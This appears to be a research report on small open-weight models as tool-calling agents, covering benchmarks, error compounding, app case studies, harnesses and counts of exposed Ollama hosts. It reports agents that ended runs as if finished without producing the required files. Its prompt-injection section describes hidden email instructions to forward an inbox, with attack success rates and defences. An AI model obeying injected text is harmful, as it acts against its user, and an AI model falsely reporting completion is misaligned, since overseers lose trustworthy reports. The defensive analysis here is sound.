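ajvikram, in *Toolcall-2B*, reports an outside run of BFCL-V4 with reasoning off. Qwen3.5 2B scored 33.9, almost 10 points below the published 43.6. Part of the difference comes from a quota on free web searches, which spoiled some of the tasks. But web search counts for only a fifth of the total, and the model scored 9.5 on it. To close the gap through web search alone, it would have had to score about 58, which is very unlikely for a model of this size. The lack of reasoning is the likeliest cause of most of the rest.

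In the same run, the model got 71% of single requests from real users right but only 18% of conversations, so the total depends heavily on the kinds of task included. When a conversation lacked a necessary function, the model succeeded 6% of the time. Fine-tuning helped mostly with single calls. The developer's own fine-tuned version gained 23 points on the other set of single requests and 4 points on conversations, but it also became more likely to attempt requests that no available tool could serve.

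These runs used 16-bit weights. Compression to 4 bits usually lowers scores by a few points at most, but extreme compression lowers them far more on long tasks, as it did for the 1-bit version of Bonsai on τ²-bench.

### A CPU test of models under 2 billion parameters

In September 2026, Shahriar and Mastoi (*Beyond Fluent Generation*) tested whether very small models can write a usable tool call without any help from the software around them. They ran five open-weight models on an ordinary processor.

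The test had 100 prompts, 20 for each of five imitation tools: weather, web search, a calculator, email and a to-do list. Every prompt named the right tool and listed all the values, so the model only had to copy them into JSON, a common text format for structured data. No tool ran. Each model answered every prompt twice, once with *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token, and once with *sampling*, which picks at random among the likely ones. A program then extracted everything from the first brace to the last in each answer and checked the tool's name and the values.

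| Model | Correct, greedy | Correct, sampling | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75% | 79% | 30.8 s |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 72% | 32% | 10.6 s |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0% | 7% | 10.4 s |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0% | 3% | 26.0 s |
| Phi-1.5 | 0% | 0% | 25.5 s |

Most of the failures were in formatting. Of the 658 wrong answers, 588 contained no usable JSON, and only 3 had the right tool and parameters but a wrong value. The models added explanations, wrote Python code or never finished their answers. Only 5 of the 1,000 answers were valid JSON as written, so even the good scores depend on the program that extracted the tool call from the text. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 1.5B got every calculation, email and to-do item right but failed all 20 weather requests.

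This is weak evidence about current models. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, most of them had no training for chat, and the researchers didn't use chat templates. Constrained decoding would have prevented most of the formatting errors, and the researchers suggest testing it next. The times are also longer than they would be with 4-bit weights, because the models ran with 32-bit weights, which are eight times the size. The researchers had devices like the Raspberry Pi in mind but didn't test on any.

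In another respect the test was too easy, since a real user doesn't name the function and list its arguments. Shahriar and Mastoi conclude that an agent should treat a small model as a "fallible proposal generator". Ordinary software should check each proposed call against a list of permissions, and the user should confirm anything important.

The researchers also tested two of the models in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. All ten attempts crashed before the model produced any output, so they rightly report this 0% as a software fault and exclude it from the models' results.

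### How errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and any failure ruins the task, an agent's chance of completing n steps is:

chance of success = pⁿ

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 44% | 20% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

A model that gets each step right 85% of the time is fine for turning on a flashlight but fails most five-step tasks. An agent that never corrected a mistake would need to get 99.9% of its steps right to complete nine out of ten of the 100-step tasks that HONOR advertises.

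The steps in a real task aren't independent. In the CPU test, Qwen2.5 1.5B had an average success rate of 75% with greedy decoding, so the formula gives it a 42% chance of making three correct calls in a row. But it would have completed every task that required three emails and failed every task that included a weather request. An average can therefore underestimate a model's success on tasks it handles well and overestimate it on others.

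The formula also assumes that the agent can't recover from errors. Suppose it notices and repairs a share r of its failed steps. The success rate per step then becomes:

p′ = p + (1 − p) × r

If the agent repairs half its failed steps, an 85% success rate per step becomes 92.5%, and the chance of completing five steps rises from 44% to 68%. With a 95% success rate per step, the chance of completing ten steps rises from 60% to 78%.

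Gemma 4 31B's results show how much a model can gain by recovering from bad tool calls. In the telecom tests by Jang and colleagues, it made 7.3 calls per task at 16-bit precision, and 19.5% of its calls were for tools it didn't have. It scored 66.7, but would have completed at most about 21% of the tasks if every such call had ruined the task.

Those errors were easy to recover from because the bad calls changed nothing and returned an error message. If an agent texts the wrong Ana, the messaging app reports success and nothing prompts a correction. Trying again also doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 1.5B would have failed the same weather request on every attempt, although with sampling it succeeded 70% of the time.

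### Harder tests for phone-class models

Scores drop sharply on longer tasks. VITA-Bench uses services such as food delivery and travel booking, with dozens of tools and a simulated customer who reveals what they want bit by bit. DeepPlanning asks for trips lasting several days or for shopping lists that satisfy many conditions at once, such as a total budget. In AndroidWorld and OSWorld-Verified, the model operates a phone or a desktop computer by looking at the screen and choosing where to tap or click. Qwen reports these scores:

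| Test | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 79.9 | 79.1 |
| AndroidWorld | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 35.6 | 41.8 |
| VITA-Bench | 22.0 | 29.8 |
| DeepPlanning | 17.6 | 18.0 |

The AndroidWorld score is impressive for a 2 GB file. It means a model small enough for a phone can finish more than half of a set of everyday tasks in Android apps, at least when it runs on a server.

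Results on VITA-Bench give reason to doubt that the high τ²-bench scores reflect a general ability to serve customers. Qwen3.5 4B beats Qwen3-Next, an older Alibaba model with 80 billion parameters, by 22 points on τ²-bench. But it scores 7.5 points lower than Qwen3-Next on VITA-Bench, which also tests customer service with tools. Qwen3.5 4B's training may have suited τ²-bench particularly well.

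Coding results are just as uneven. MiniCPM5-2B, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, scores 46.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source projects, against 33.6 for Qwen3.5 4B. But Qwen scores higher on the harder SWE-bench Pro (28.2 to 14.4) and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of technical tasks in a command-line terminal (25.8 to 8.6). According to eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests*, OpenBMB ran or reproduced most of these tests itself.

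### Laptop-class models and the frontier

Laptop-class models are much better at coding. Alibaba Cloud published the SWE-bench scores below, and *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the others. MCPMark and Tool Decathlon test long tasks that use real services, such as code repositories and databases.

| Test | Gemma 4 26B A4B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
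| SWE-bench Verified | 17.4 | 52.0 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 13.8 | 35.7 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34.2 | 42.9 | 41.6 | 51.5 |
| MCPMark | 14.2 | 18.1 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| Tool Decathlon | – | 21.2 | 31.5 | 26.9 |

Alibaba's tests may favour its own models. Gemma 4 26B A4B's SWE-bench score is so low compared with its other results that the harness may not have suited it. In McCullough's independent figures, Gemma 4 31B leads Qwen3.5 27B by 36% to 33% on a hard set of terminal tasks, which fits the small lead in the table.

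智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) gives the score of the new Qwen4-35B-A3B on version 5 of the Intelligence Index as 25, the highest of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. Alibaba's previous model for laptops, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 20. (That model had scored 52 on an earlier version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, so scores from different versions can't be compared.)

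The best hosted models are far ahead. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 36. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the gap is probably at least as large now.

The clearest comparison on a single test comes from FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 tasks from real software projects and counts a change as successful only if a maintainer would accept it. Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 16.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46. The Qwen model does much better on some other coding tests, such as DeepSWE, where it scores 61.8. Even the best models still fail many tasks on the newest tests. In October, the top scores were 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 78% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office automation.

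Qwen4's index score is for its highest reasoning effort, which is more realistic on a good graphics card than on a phone. 智东西 reports that one developer ran a 4-bit copy at 123 tokens a second on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer card from 2020. A 3-bit copy needs only 18 GB of memory, though it may lose some quality.

Small models have also done badly on long tasks they must do alone. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* reports a final balance of $463 for the hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B. The best model on record finished with $16,843.

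### What each class can do

The grades below use the best score for each class. "Usually" means at least 75 out of 100, "sometimes" means 40 to 74, and "rarely" means less than 40. A dash means there is no suitable score.

| Task | Phone-class | Laptop-class |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out one command from a short, fixed list | Usually (90, after fine-tuning) | – |
| Make the right call for one request, with new tools | Sometimes (71) | – |
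| Serve a customer under a written policy | Usually (80) | Usually (81) |
| Operate Android apps through the screen | Sometimes (59) | Sometimes (58) |
| Fix a known bug in a software project | Sometimes (46) | Usually (75) |
| Operate a desktop computer through the screen | Rarely (36) | Sometimes (42) |
| Do technical work in a terminal | Rarely (26) | Sometimes (52) |
| Complete long tasks across real online services | – | Rarely (37) |
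| Plan a trip or purchases under many conditions | Rarely (18) | Rarely (18) |
| Write code that a project's maintainer would accept | – | Rarely (16) |
| Run a simulated business for a year | – | Rarely (lost money) |

Laptop-class models presumably handle the first two tasks at least as well as phone-class models. The score of 71 for single calls comes from a 2-billion-parameter model with reasoning off, so the best phone-class models probably score higher.

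Small models running on a phone can probably handle customer service tasks only some of the time. The score of 80 came from one model, running uncompressed and reasoning at length, and the best Gemma that fits on a phone scores 42. Even at 80, one customer in five gets the wrong result. That error rate is tolerable when someone reads the model's drafts before they go out, but not when the model can issue refunds without asking.

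## What happens when small models are put to work in real applications?

In working products, small models do best when they have one narrow job and ordinary code does the rest. Two projects from 2026, a word game for Android phones and a home-automation system, show why.

### A word game on a phone

William Oliveira built the word game Palabrita alone in five days and describes the work in *Less Is More*. Players guess a hidden word using hints in Portuguese, English or Spanish. Oliveira first asked a small model to invent the whole puzzle, including the word, category, difficulty and five hints, and return it as JSON. The model called no tools, but a tool call is also structured output and can fail in the same ways.

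| Failure | Example | How often | Oliveira's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra marks around the JSON | "Code fences", which mark text as code | Most early answers; 20–30% after the prompt forbade them | Code strips the marks |
| Translated keys | "dicas" instead of "hints" | About 15–20% of the readable answers from Qwen3 0.6B | Code recognizes each field by its type of value |
| Broken characters | A stray symbol inside "gato" | Under 5% | Code removes them |
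| Valid JSON with a wrong value | "ventana", which has seven letters, when the prompt asked for five | 30–50% at first; 10–15% with stricter prompts | The app chooses the word |
| Repetitive answers | Nearly identical hints | After about three puzzles with Qwen3 0.6B, five to seven with Gemma 4 E2B | A fresh session every five puzzles |

Oliveira also mentions answers that break off partway, but doesn't say how often this happened.

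Code can repair bad formatting because the right content is still there, but it can't fix a word of the wrong length. Oliveira tried stricter prompts, and an example of a word the app would reject worked better than an instruction to count carefully. Including the error in the retry prompt also worked better than repeating the request. At least one word in ten still had the wrong length, so Oliveira changed the app to pick words from a prepared list and have the model write three hints. If the model fails, the app shows stock hints, such as the number of letters.

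This also made the game fast enough to use. Generating seven full puzzles at first launch had taken one to three minutes, while a set of hints takes one or two seconds.

Constrained decoding could even have forced the model to write exactly five letters, but not to choose five that spell a real word.

Shahriar and Mastoi found few wrong values, but their models only had to copy values from the prompt. The program also recorded only the first error in each answer, so broken JSON could hide a wrong value. Once an app repairs the formatting, wrong values are likely to become the main problem.

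Oliveira's percentages are estimates from development, not controlled measurements. He caused at least one early problem himself by writing a prompt in the style of hosted models, with instructions for Gemma to answer through "the provided function" when the app hadn't provided one.

### Five jobs in a home-automation system

Wactorz is an open-source program that controls lights, locks and other devices through the home-automation platform Home Assistant. It uses language models for five separate jobs:

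- **Intent:** decide whether a request is an immediate command, a question about the set-up, a lasting rule or something else.
- **Action type:** sort Home Assistant requests further, for example into "create automation" or "list devices".
- **Device control:** write the calls that operate the right devices.
- **Planning:** design an automation, such as one that turns on a light when a door opens.
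- **Code:** write the Python code that an automation needs.

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* tested nine models on 280 cases based on a real household and a real office. The table gives the percentage of cases each model got right.

| Model | Intent (36 cases) | Action type (28) | Device control (116) | Planning (50) | Code (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50.0 | 71.4 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 24.0 |
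| Qwen3.5 2B | 61.1 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 30.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 91.7 | 92.9 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 38.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83.3 | 89.3 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 91.7 | 96.4 | 81.9 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86.1 | 89.3 | 95.7 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.7 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 80.6 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 82.0 | 94.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 94.4 | 92.9 | 99.1 | 84.0 | 100.0 |

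Phone-class models can sort requests about as well as hosted models. Gemma 4 E4B got one fewer intent case right than Sonnet 5, but one more action-type case right. It was clearly worse than Sonnet 5 at device control and planning.

Gemma 4 26B, a laptop-class model, showed no statistically significant difference from either hosted model on the first four jobs. With so few cases, the test could easily miss a real gap. In device control, for example, Sonnet 5 was right in all five cases where it and Gemma differed.

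On coding tasks, Sonnet 5 solved ten cases that Gemma 4 26B failed, and Gemma solved none that Sonnet failed. Even Haiku 4.5, a small hosted model, solved eight cases that Gemma failed, while Gemma solved one that Haiku failed. Gemma did well when the task was mostly ordinary Python, but lost most of its points on functions specific to Wactorz, such as those that run whenever a new message arrives. The prompt explained these functions with examples of right and wrong use, so Gemma seems to have trouble following unfamiliar rules that conflict with common coding habits.

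Gemma 4 E4B did much better overall than Qwen3.5 4B, although Qwen scores almost twice as high on τ²-bench. One possible reason is that Google trained these Gemma versions for 4-bit weights, while the Qwen versions were compressed after training. Qwen's speed and response times also imply that its answers on the coding tasks were only about 120 tokens long, far too short for the long reasoning behind its benchmark scores.

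All the local models ran on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a small workstation with 128 GB of memory. A phone would be much slower, especially at device control, where the prompt lists every device in the building and averages over 20,000 tokens. Gemma 4 E2B took 3.7 seconds per device-control call on the workstation. Oliveira measured the same model processing about 400 prompt tokens a second on a Pixel 7 Pro, so processing the device-control prompt alone would take around 50 seconds on that phone.

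Wactorz makes this worse by putting the device list after the user's request, so the model can't reuse its cached work on the list. A phone version should put the list first or use an ordinary search to select the few devices that match the request.

### Knowing when not to act

In 39 of the device-control cases, the user asked for a device that the building didn't have, and the right response was to do nothing. Gemma 4 E2B operated some other device in 87% of these cases, and Qwen3.5 2B did so in two thirds.

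Qwen3.5 4B made the opposite mistake, doing nothing in 56 of the 77 cases where it should have acted. Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list every time, so its 33.6% score comes entirely from requests that were impossible to fulfill.

Gemma 4 E2B scores slightly higher than Qwen3.5 4B at device control, but the overall scores don't distinguish between doing nothing and operating the wrong device. Operating the wrong device is more serious because it could unlock a door, while doing nothing is merely annoying.

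When models wrongly acted on these requests, 53 of their 70 calls named a device that existed, so a grammar that allows only real device names wouldn't solve the problem. The harness needs a separate check that the device in the call is the one the user asked for.

### Routing and the label "on-device"

Both projects suggest the same design. Each model call has one narrow job and as few options as possible. Ordinary code checks the output, and if the check fails, the harness calls the model again with an explanation of what went wrong. If the small model still can't do a job well enough, the harness can *route* that job to a larger model, which often runs on a server.

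The Wactorz researchers tested routing on a working installation. They made 46 requests under each of three arrangements, and a person judged whether the system did what the user wanted and nothing else.

| Where the models ran | Successful requests | Cost of hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs on a server | 40 of 46 | $2.47 |
| Planning and code on a server, the rest local | 39 of 46 | $0.70 |
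| All jobs local | 36 of 46 | $0 |

Routing cut costs by 72% with almost no loss of quality. The differences are small enough to be partly chance, and the single judge knew which arrangement was in use. Some failures had nothing to do with the models. A Wactorz function that should have returned recent sensor readings always returned an empty result, so correct code kept counting zero.

The mixed arrangement is only partly on-device. Commands like "turn off the TV" stay in the house, but the planning prompt includes the device list, so the provider gets an inventory of the home the first time the user asks for an automation. The cost saving is therefore a poor measure of how much privacy the user gains.

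Wactorz routes requests by type of job, so its developers can tell users in advance which ones leave the house. Other systems decide for each request, for example by sending it to a hosted model when the small model's confidence is low. This approach adapts better to hard cases, but users can't easily predict what the app will send. Developers who call an app "on-device" should say whether it ever uses a hosted model and what it does when none is available. For Wactorz, the all-local result suggests that most requests would still work if the provider cut off access.

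### Small models in general agent harnesses

People also connect small models to general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, which give one model many tools and let it plan its own work. In *OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5 9B in both agents and tested them on PinchBench, a set of personal-assistant tasks, and GAIA, a harder test that requires research and reasoning. They then kept the Qwen model and rebuilt the harness around it, with new prompts, tool descriptions and runtime settings.

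| Harness and test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 9B, same harness | Qwen3.5 9B, rebuilt harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, PinchBench | 96.0% | 62.3% | 88.4% |
| Hermes Agent, PinchBench | 93.5% | 68.7% | 87.9% |
| OpenClaw, GAIA | 58.0% | 19.2% | 41.5% |
| Hermes Agent, GAIA | 55.1% | 22.4% | 40.8% |

Much of the loss thus came from a harness designed for a different model. The remaining gap on GAIA is probably due to the model itself. The gains may be smaller on a user's own tasks, because the researchers chose which changes to keep based partly on standard benchmarks, including GAIA.

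Saad-Falcon and colleagues' method further complicates the label "on-device" because it uses a hosted model to review records of the local agent's failures and suggest changes to the harness. The agent then runs without the hosted model, so the user's everyday requests stay local, but some past ones may go to a provider during tuning. They also advertise on-device results within 3.2 points of the best cloud model, but that figure comes from a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, which would take up 61 GB at 4 bits, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold.

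The choice of harness also makes a large difference for phone-class models. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran five harnesses on 18 tasks, including cleaning data and editing files, using a computer with an 8 GB graphics card. A program scored each agent's output files from 0 to 1.

| Harness | Qwen3.5 0.8B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
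| pi | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| goose | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| OpenCode | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| mini-swe-agent | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Wang and Huang built Mingbird, which is one reason for some caution about its lead. Another is that its score with the smallest model fell to 0.50 and 0.43 in repeat runs. But even across the other four harnesses, the same 4B model's scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.89.

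Having few tools isn't enough if they don't suit the model. The harness pi has only four tools and did well with the 4B model. Mini-swe-agent has only a shell and did worst, mainly because it requires a shell command in every reply and the small Qwen models kept getting the format wrong.

The smallest model also got stuck in loops. In pi, which has no separate tool for listing folders, it tried 274 times to list a folder with a faulty shell command. Pi added each error message to the context until the context was full. Mingbird has a tool that lists folders directly. When the model started repeating itself, Mingbird blocked the call and cleared part of the context, and the model finished the task.

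Wang and Huang then turned off one of Mingbird's rules against repeated calls. Without it, the smallest model produced no files on eight tasks where it had produced some with the rule on, and the reverse never happened. Retries therefore need a limit, and error messages alone may not stop a small model from repeating the same call.

Across all the harnesses and models, 127 of 357 runs produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, as if the agent had finished. Mingbird checks for missing files before it marks a task as done, but turning these checks off made no statistically significant difference to its scores.

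Checking an agent's work may help larger models more than smaller ones. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports success rates of 80.0% for a 4-bit model with 9 billion parameters and 98.7% for Qwen3.5 27B. Stronger models made fewer mistakes with their tools, so a larger share of their failures came from reasoning and from not checking their work. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B sometimes put a file in the right place with the wrong contents, which a check for missing files wouldn't catch. The researchers suggest having the agent reopen its files with the software that will later use them.

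### Instructions hidden in content

An agent that reads emails or web pages may find instructions there that the user never gave. For example, a hidden line in an email could tell the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. This attack is called *prompt injection*. It works because the model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text and may not distinguish between them.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested 15 open-weight models in AgentDojo, which simulates email, chat, banking and travel booking. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's goal. These are the results for some of the models without any added defence:

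| Model | User's tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 38.5% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 41.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 63.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 80.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.4% | 12.3% |

The smallest Gemma fails most of the user's tasks, and a model that can't do what the user wants often can't do what an attacker wants either, so falling for fewer attacks doesn't necessarily mean it is better at recognizing them. Qwen3.5 4B is more worrying because it fits on a phone, completes most tasks even with reasoning off, and falls for one attack in five.

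Small models did worst when the only task was to summarize a web page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used 100 injections found on real websites. Small models followed them 4.2% of the time and pointed them out 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% and 25.1% for closed models. The two studies are compatible if small models are easier to mislead but often too weak to carry out a harmful action. In that case, more capable small models could be more dangerous unless developers also train them to resist injections.

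The page's format also affects how often small models follow injections. They followed 8% of injections when they received the page as plain text, which removes signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. Phone apps have good reason to use plain text because it takes far fewer tokens than the page's full code.

A model's vulnerability to attack depends on more than its size. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 464 participants in which attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. A model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. This fits the Qwen3.5 results, where the larger model was both more capable and harder to attack.

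OpenClaw's developers advise against using small models for agents that have tools or read untrusted content. For people who do so anyway, OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* recommends read-only tools, a sandbox and a strict list of permitted actions.

Small models can't reliably write such restrictions themselves. Xu and colleagues tested a defence in which the agent's own model writes a security policy for each task, and attacks still got through on 14 of the 15 models. Their system, CapLite, leaves security decisions to ordinary code. The model must commit to every action that changes something before it reads any outside content. The code then checks that details such as recipients and amounts appear in the user's request, and asks the user about any that don't.

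None of the 13,935 attacks in the main test succeeded against CapLite. But CapLite also reduced the average share of tasks completed without any attack from 59.4% to 28.1%, mostly because small models are bad at planning all their actions in advance. CapLite doesn't control the wording of messages either, so hidden text could still influence what the agent writes to the right person.

One drawback is that users have to confirm more actions. If someone asks the agent to text Ana and the agent finds her number in the contacts, CapLite requires confirmation before the text is sent, because the number wasn't in the request.

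## How many phones and laptops hold such a model?

Nobody knows how many personal devices hold an open-weight model that can call tools. For late 2026, rough assumptions give a range of about 4 million to 110 million. Most of that uncertainty is about phones, where users may barely notice that an app has downloaded a model.

There is no count of the phones and laptops that hold such a model, because a downloaded model needs no account or activation code, and copying it to another device or deleting it leaves no public record.

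### Four different numbers

Someone who asks how many devices "have" a local model could mean any of four numbers, each a part of the one before:

1. devices able to run a useful model
2. devices that hold the weights
3. devices where a harness connects the model to tools
4. devices where someone uses the model as an agent

For example, a new laptop with 16 GB of memory can run a model. It holds one after its owner downloads Qwen3.5 4B through Ollama, and it has tools connected after the owner adds an MCP server for files. It counts as running an agent only if the owner then has the model work through a task, such as sorting those files.

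On many devices that hold a small open-weight model, the model never calls a tool. For example, a phone with the word game Palabrita may hold Gemma 4 E2B, but the game gives the model no tools.

### The 140 million devices with Gemini Nano

Google announced in April 2026 that Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices, and it doesn't appear to have published a newer total. The 140 million figure is the largest relevant one and the closest to a count of devices that hold a model's weights, although "available" may also include phones that could download Nano but haven't yet.

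These are not open-weight copies, because Android manages the model and the user never gets a file to copy or share. They also don't include the Gemma-based Nano 4, which no phone on sale in April had. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* that Nano 4 worked on only seven phone models by late August.

Gemini Nano may reduce the number of open-weight models on phones. In the talk *Gemini Nano on Android* (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026), Google staff put the models that Android ships at roughly 3 to 4 GB in total. That is a large download for one app, so developers who can use the copy shared between apps have a good reason not to add their own model.

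In April, even the developer preview still lacked tool calling (9to5Google, 2026), so few of the 140 million devices can have had tools connected to Nano through Google's public interface. A month later, Google was still inviting developers to an early access programme for putting app functions into production (Android Developers Blog, 2026). Long tasks were also difficult because, under Google's documented rules in August, an app could run Nano only while the app was open on the screen, according to notes published with Muntenescu and Gaymond's talk.

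Google's newest AI features for Android, called Gemini Intelligence, have stricter requirements than Nano itself. They need 12 GB of memory, a flagship chip and at least version 3 of Nano. Android Authority's *Gemini Intelligence requirements mean most Android phones are going to miss out* (2026) notes that this excludes the Pixel 9 series, which can run Nano. Google extended Gemini Intelligence to the Pixel 10 and the Motorola Signature 27 in November (Thirumalai, *Gemini Intelligence*, 2026).

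Many laptops hold Nano too. By default, the desktop version of Chrome downloads the model in a multi-gigabyte file called weights.bin, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). The computer needs more than 4 GB of graphics memory, at least 16 GB of ordinary memory, 22 GB of free storage and a supported operating system, according to Voss, a blogger who went through Google's documentation. If the computer qualifies and a web page or extension tries to use the model, Chrome downloads the file without asking.

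Google describes Nano as Android's model when it gives the figure of 140 million, so the figure probably excludes these computers. They also hold a model their owners never chose, but its weights are closed.

### Downloads and app installs

Download counts are a poor substitute for a count of devices. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a security advisory about Ollama, gives 100 million downloads from Docker Hub, a site that distributes software packaged for servers and other computers. These are downloads of Ollama, not of any model. A company may download the package thousands of times because its test systems start from scratch every night, or download it once and copy it to every machine.

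Hugging Face's download counts don't measure how many devices hold a model. One download can end up on every laptop in a classroom or on none. An app can also fetch its model from the developer's own server, and Hugging Face doesn't count that download.

Install counts for AI Edge Gallery and PocketPal would better indicate how many phones hold such a model, but Google Play shows installs only in broad bands, such as "1M+", and Apple's App Store shows none. Android users can also install AI Edge Gallery from GitHub instead of Google Play.

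Even an exact install count could overstate how many devices hold such a model. AI Edge Gallery and PocketPal both let users choose a model after installation, so someone can install either app and never download any weights. Once a user has downloaded a model, AI Edge Gallery offers tools straight away, while PocketPal may offer only a chat window. People who try either app once may also delete it within a week, which removes the weights but doesn't lower the store's total.

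### The scan of Ollama hosts

The most detailed evidence about open-weight models on people's machines comes from internet scans. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but if the owner changes one setting, it accepts them from anywhere without a password. A scanner can then request the machine's list of models.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes the largest such project. Over 293 days, the security company's research group, SentinelLABS, and the internet-scanning company Censys made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. About 30% of the hosts were in China and just over 20% in the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*.

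Most of these hosts weren't visible for long. The scanners observed 36% of them only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Across all hosts, about 5,000 were reachable 87% of the time and were actively running 1.8 models each, on average.

The models were mostly small enough for personal computers. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, on 26% of hosts, followed closely by those with 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the most common families. Of the compressed formats and precisions recorded, 72% were 4-bit.

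Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports an earlier one-day scan in which 36% of the models running at the time took up less than 2 GB, 76% less than 5 GB and 87% less than 10 GB. So at least a third would have fit on a good phone and most on a laptop, whatever machines they were actually running on.

### What "tool calling" means in the scan

The most quoted result of the SentinelOne scan, and the easiest to misread, is that over 48% of the hosts, or about 84,000, advertised tool calling.

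When a program queries Ollama about a model, the response includes a list of what the model supports, such as text completion, images or tools. "Tools" means the model can write tool calls in a format Ollama recognizes. The list doesn't indicate whether a harness executes those calls. The label would be the same on a laptop whose owner has only chatted with Qwen3 as on one with an agent that can delete files.

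The 48% is the share of hosts that hold a tool-calling model. It doesn't measure how many hosts have tools connected, let alone how many people use the model as an agent. SentinelOne overstates this when it describes such hosts as "wired to interface with external software, APIs, or file systems", and SecurityWeek makes the same mistake when it reports that roughly half of the hosts could execute code.

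The owner of an open Ollama host may not have chosen the model on it, because anyone who can reach the host can load new models. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that the security company Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of 7,675 open hosts in November 2026. Some had models loaded from unfamiliar addresses, and others had entries whose names seemed to mark the host for later.

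*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough academic study, found that the most common model in its year of scans was SmolLM2 135M, which has half as many parameters as FunctionGemma. By January 2026 it was on about 6,400 hosts a day. A model this small is of little use as a general agent, but it is a quick download for someone who wants to test whether a host works, which might help explain why it was so common.

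### How many hosts are in people's homes?

The SentinelOne scan found 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, when hosts were sorted by type of network. But when they were sorted into broader groups, 32% were on telecom and residential networks and another 32% were on the largest cloud platforms. Between 16% and 19% of hosts couldn't be classified, depending on the method.

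Xu and colleagues found a much lower share by looking at the names that network operators give to internet addresses. Of the addresses in their study, 6.3% had a name typical of a home connection, and another 3.3% belonged to named telecom companies. But 57% of the addresses had no name. Among those with a name, home connections made up 14.5% and cloud or hosting companies 57%.

The true share of home machines is therefore probably between 6% and 56%. The upper figure is likely too high because telecom companies also connect offices and run servers. Hosts that stayed visible for months were even less likely to be at home. Only 1.1% of the addresses that Xu and colleagues observed on more than 180 days had a home-style name.

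Home connections may also be overrepresented in the total number of addresses, because internet providers often give a household a new address and a scan may then count one computer several times. SentinelOne's telecom and residential hosts held more models on average than other hosts but were less often running one, as one would expect of personal computers that people use for other things.

### Later counts

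A total collected over many months is much larger than the number of hosts open at one time. Xu and colleagues found 152,137 addresses over 362 days of scanning, but only 16,059 on the last day. On a typical day, about 775 addresses appeared and 761 disappeared. SentinelOne found 175,108 hosts in total, but its 7.23 million observations average about 24,700 a day, so it can't have found more than that many different hosts on an average day.

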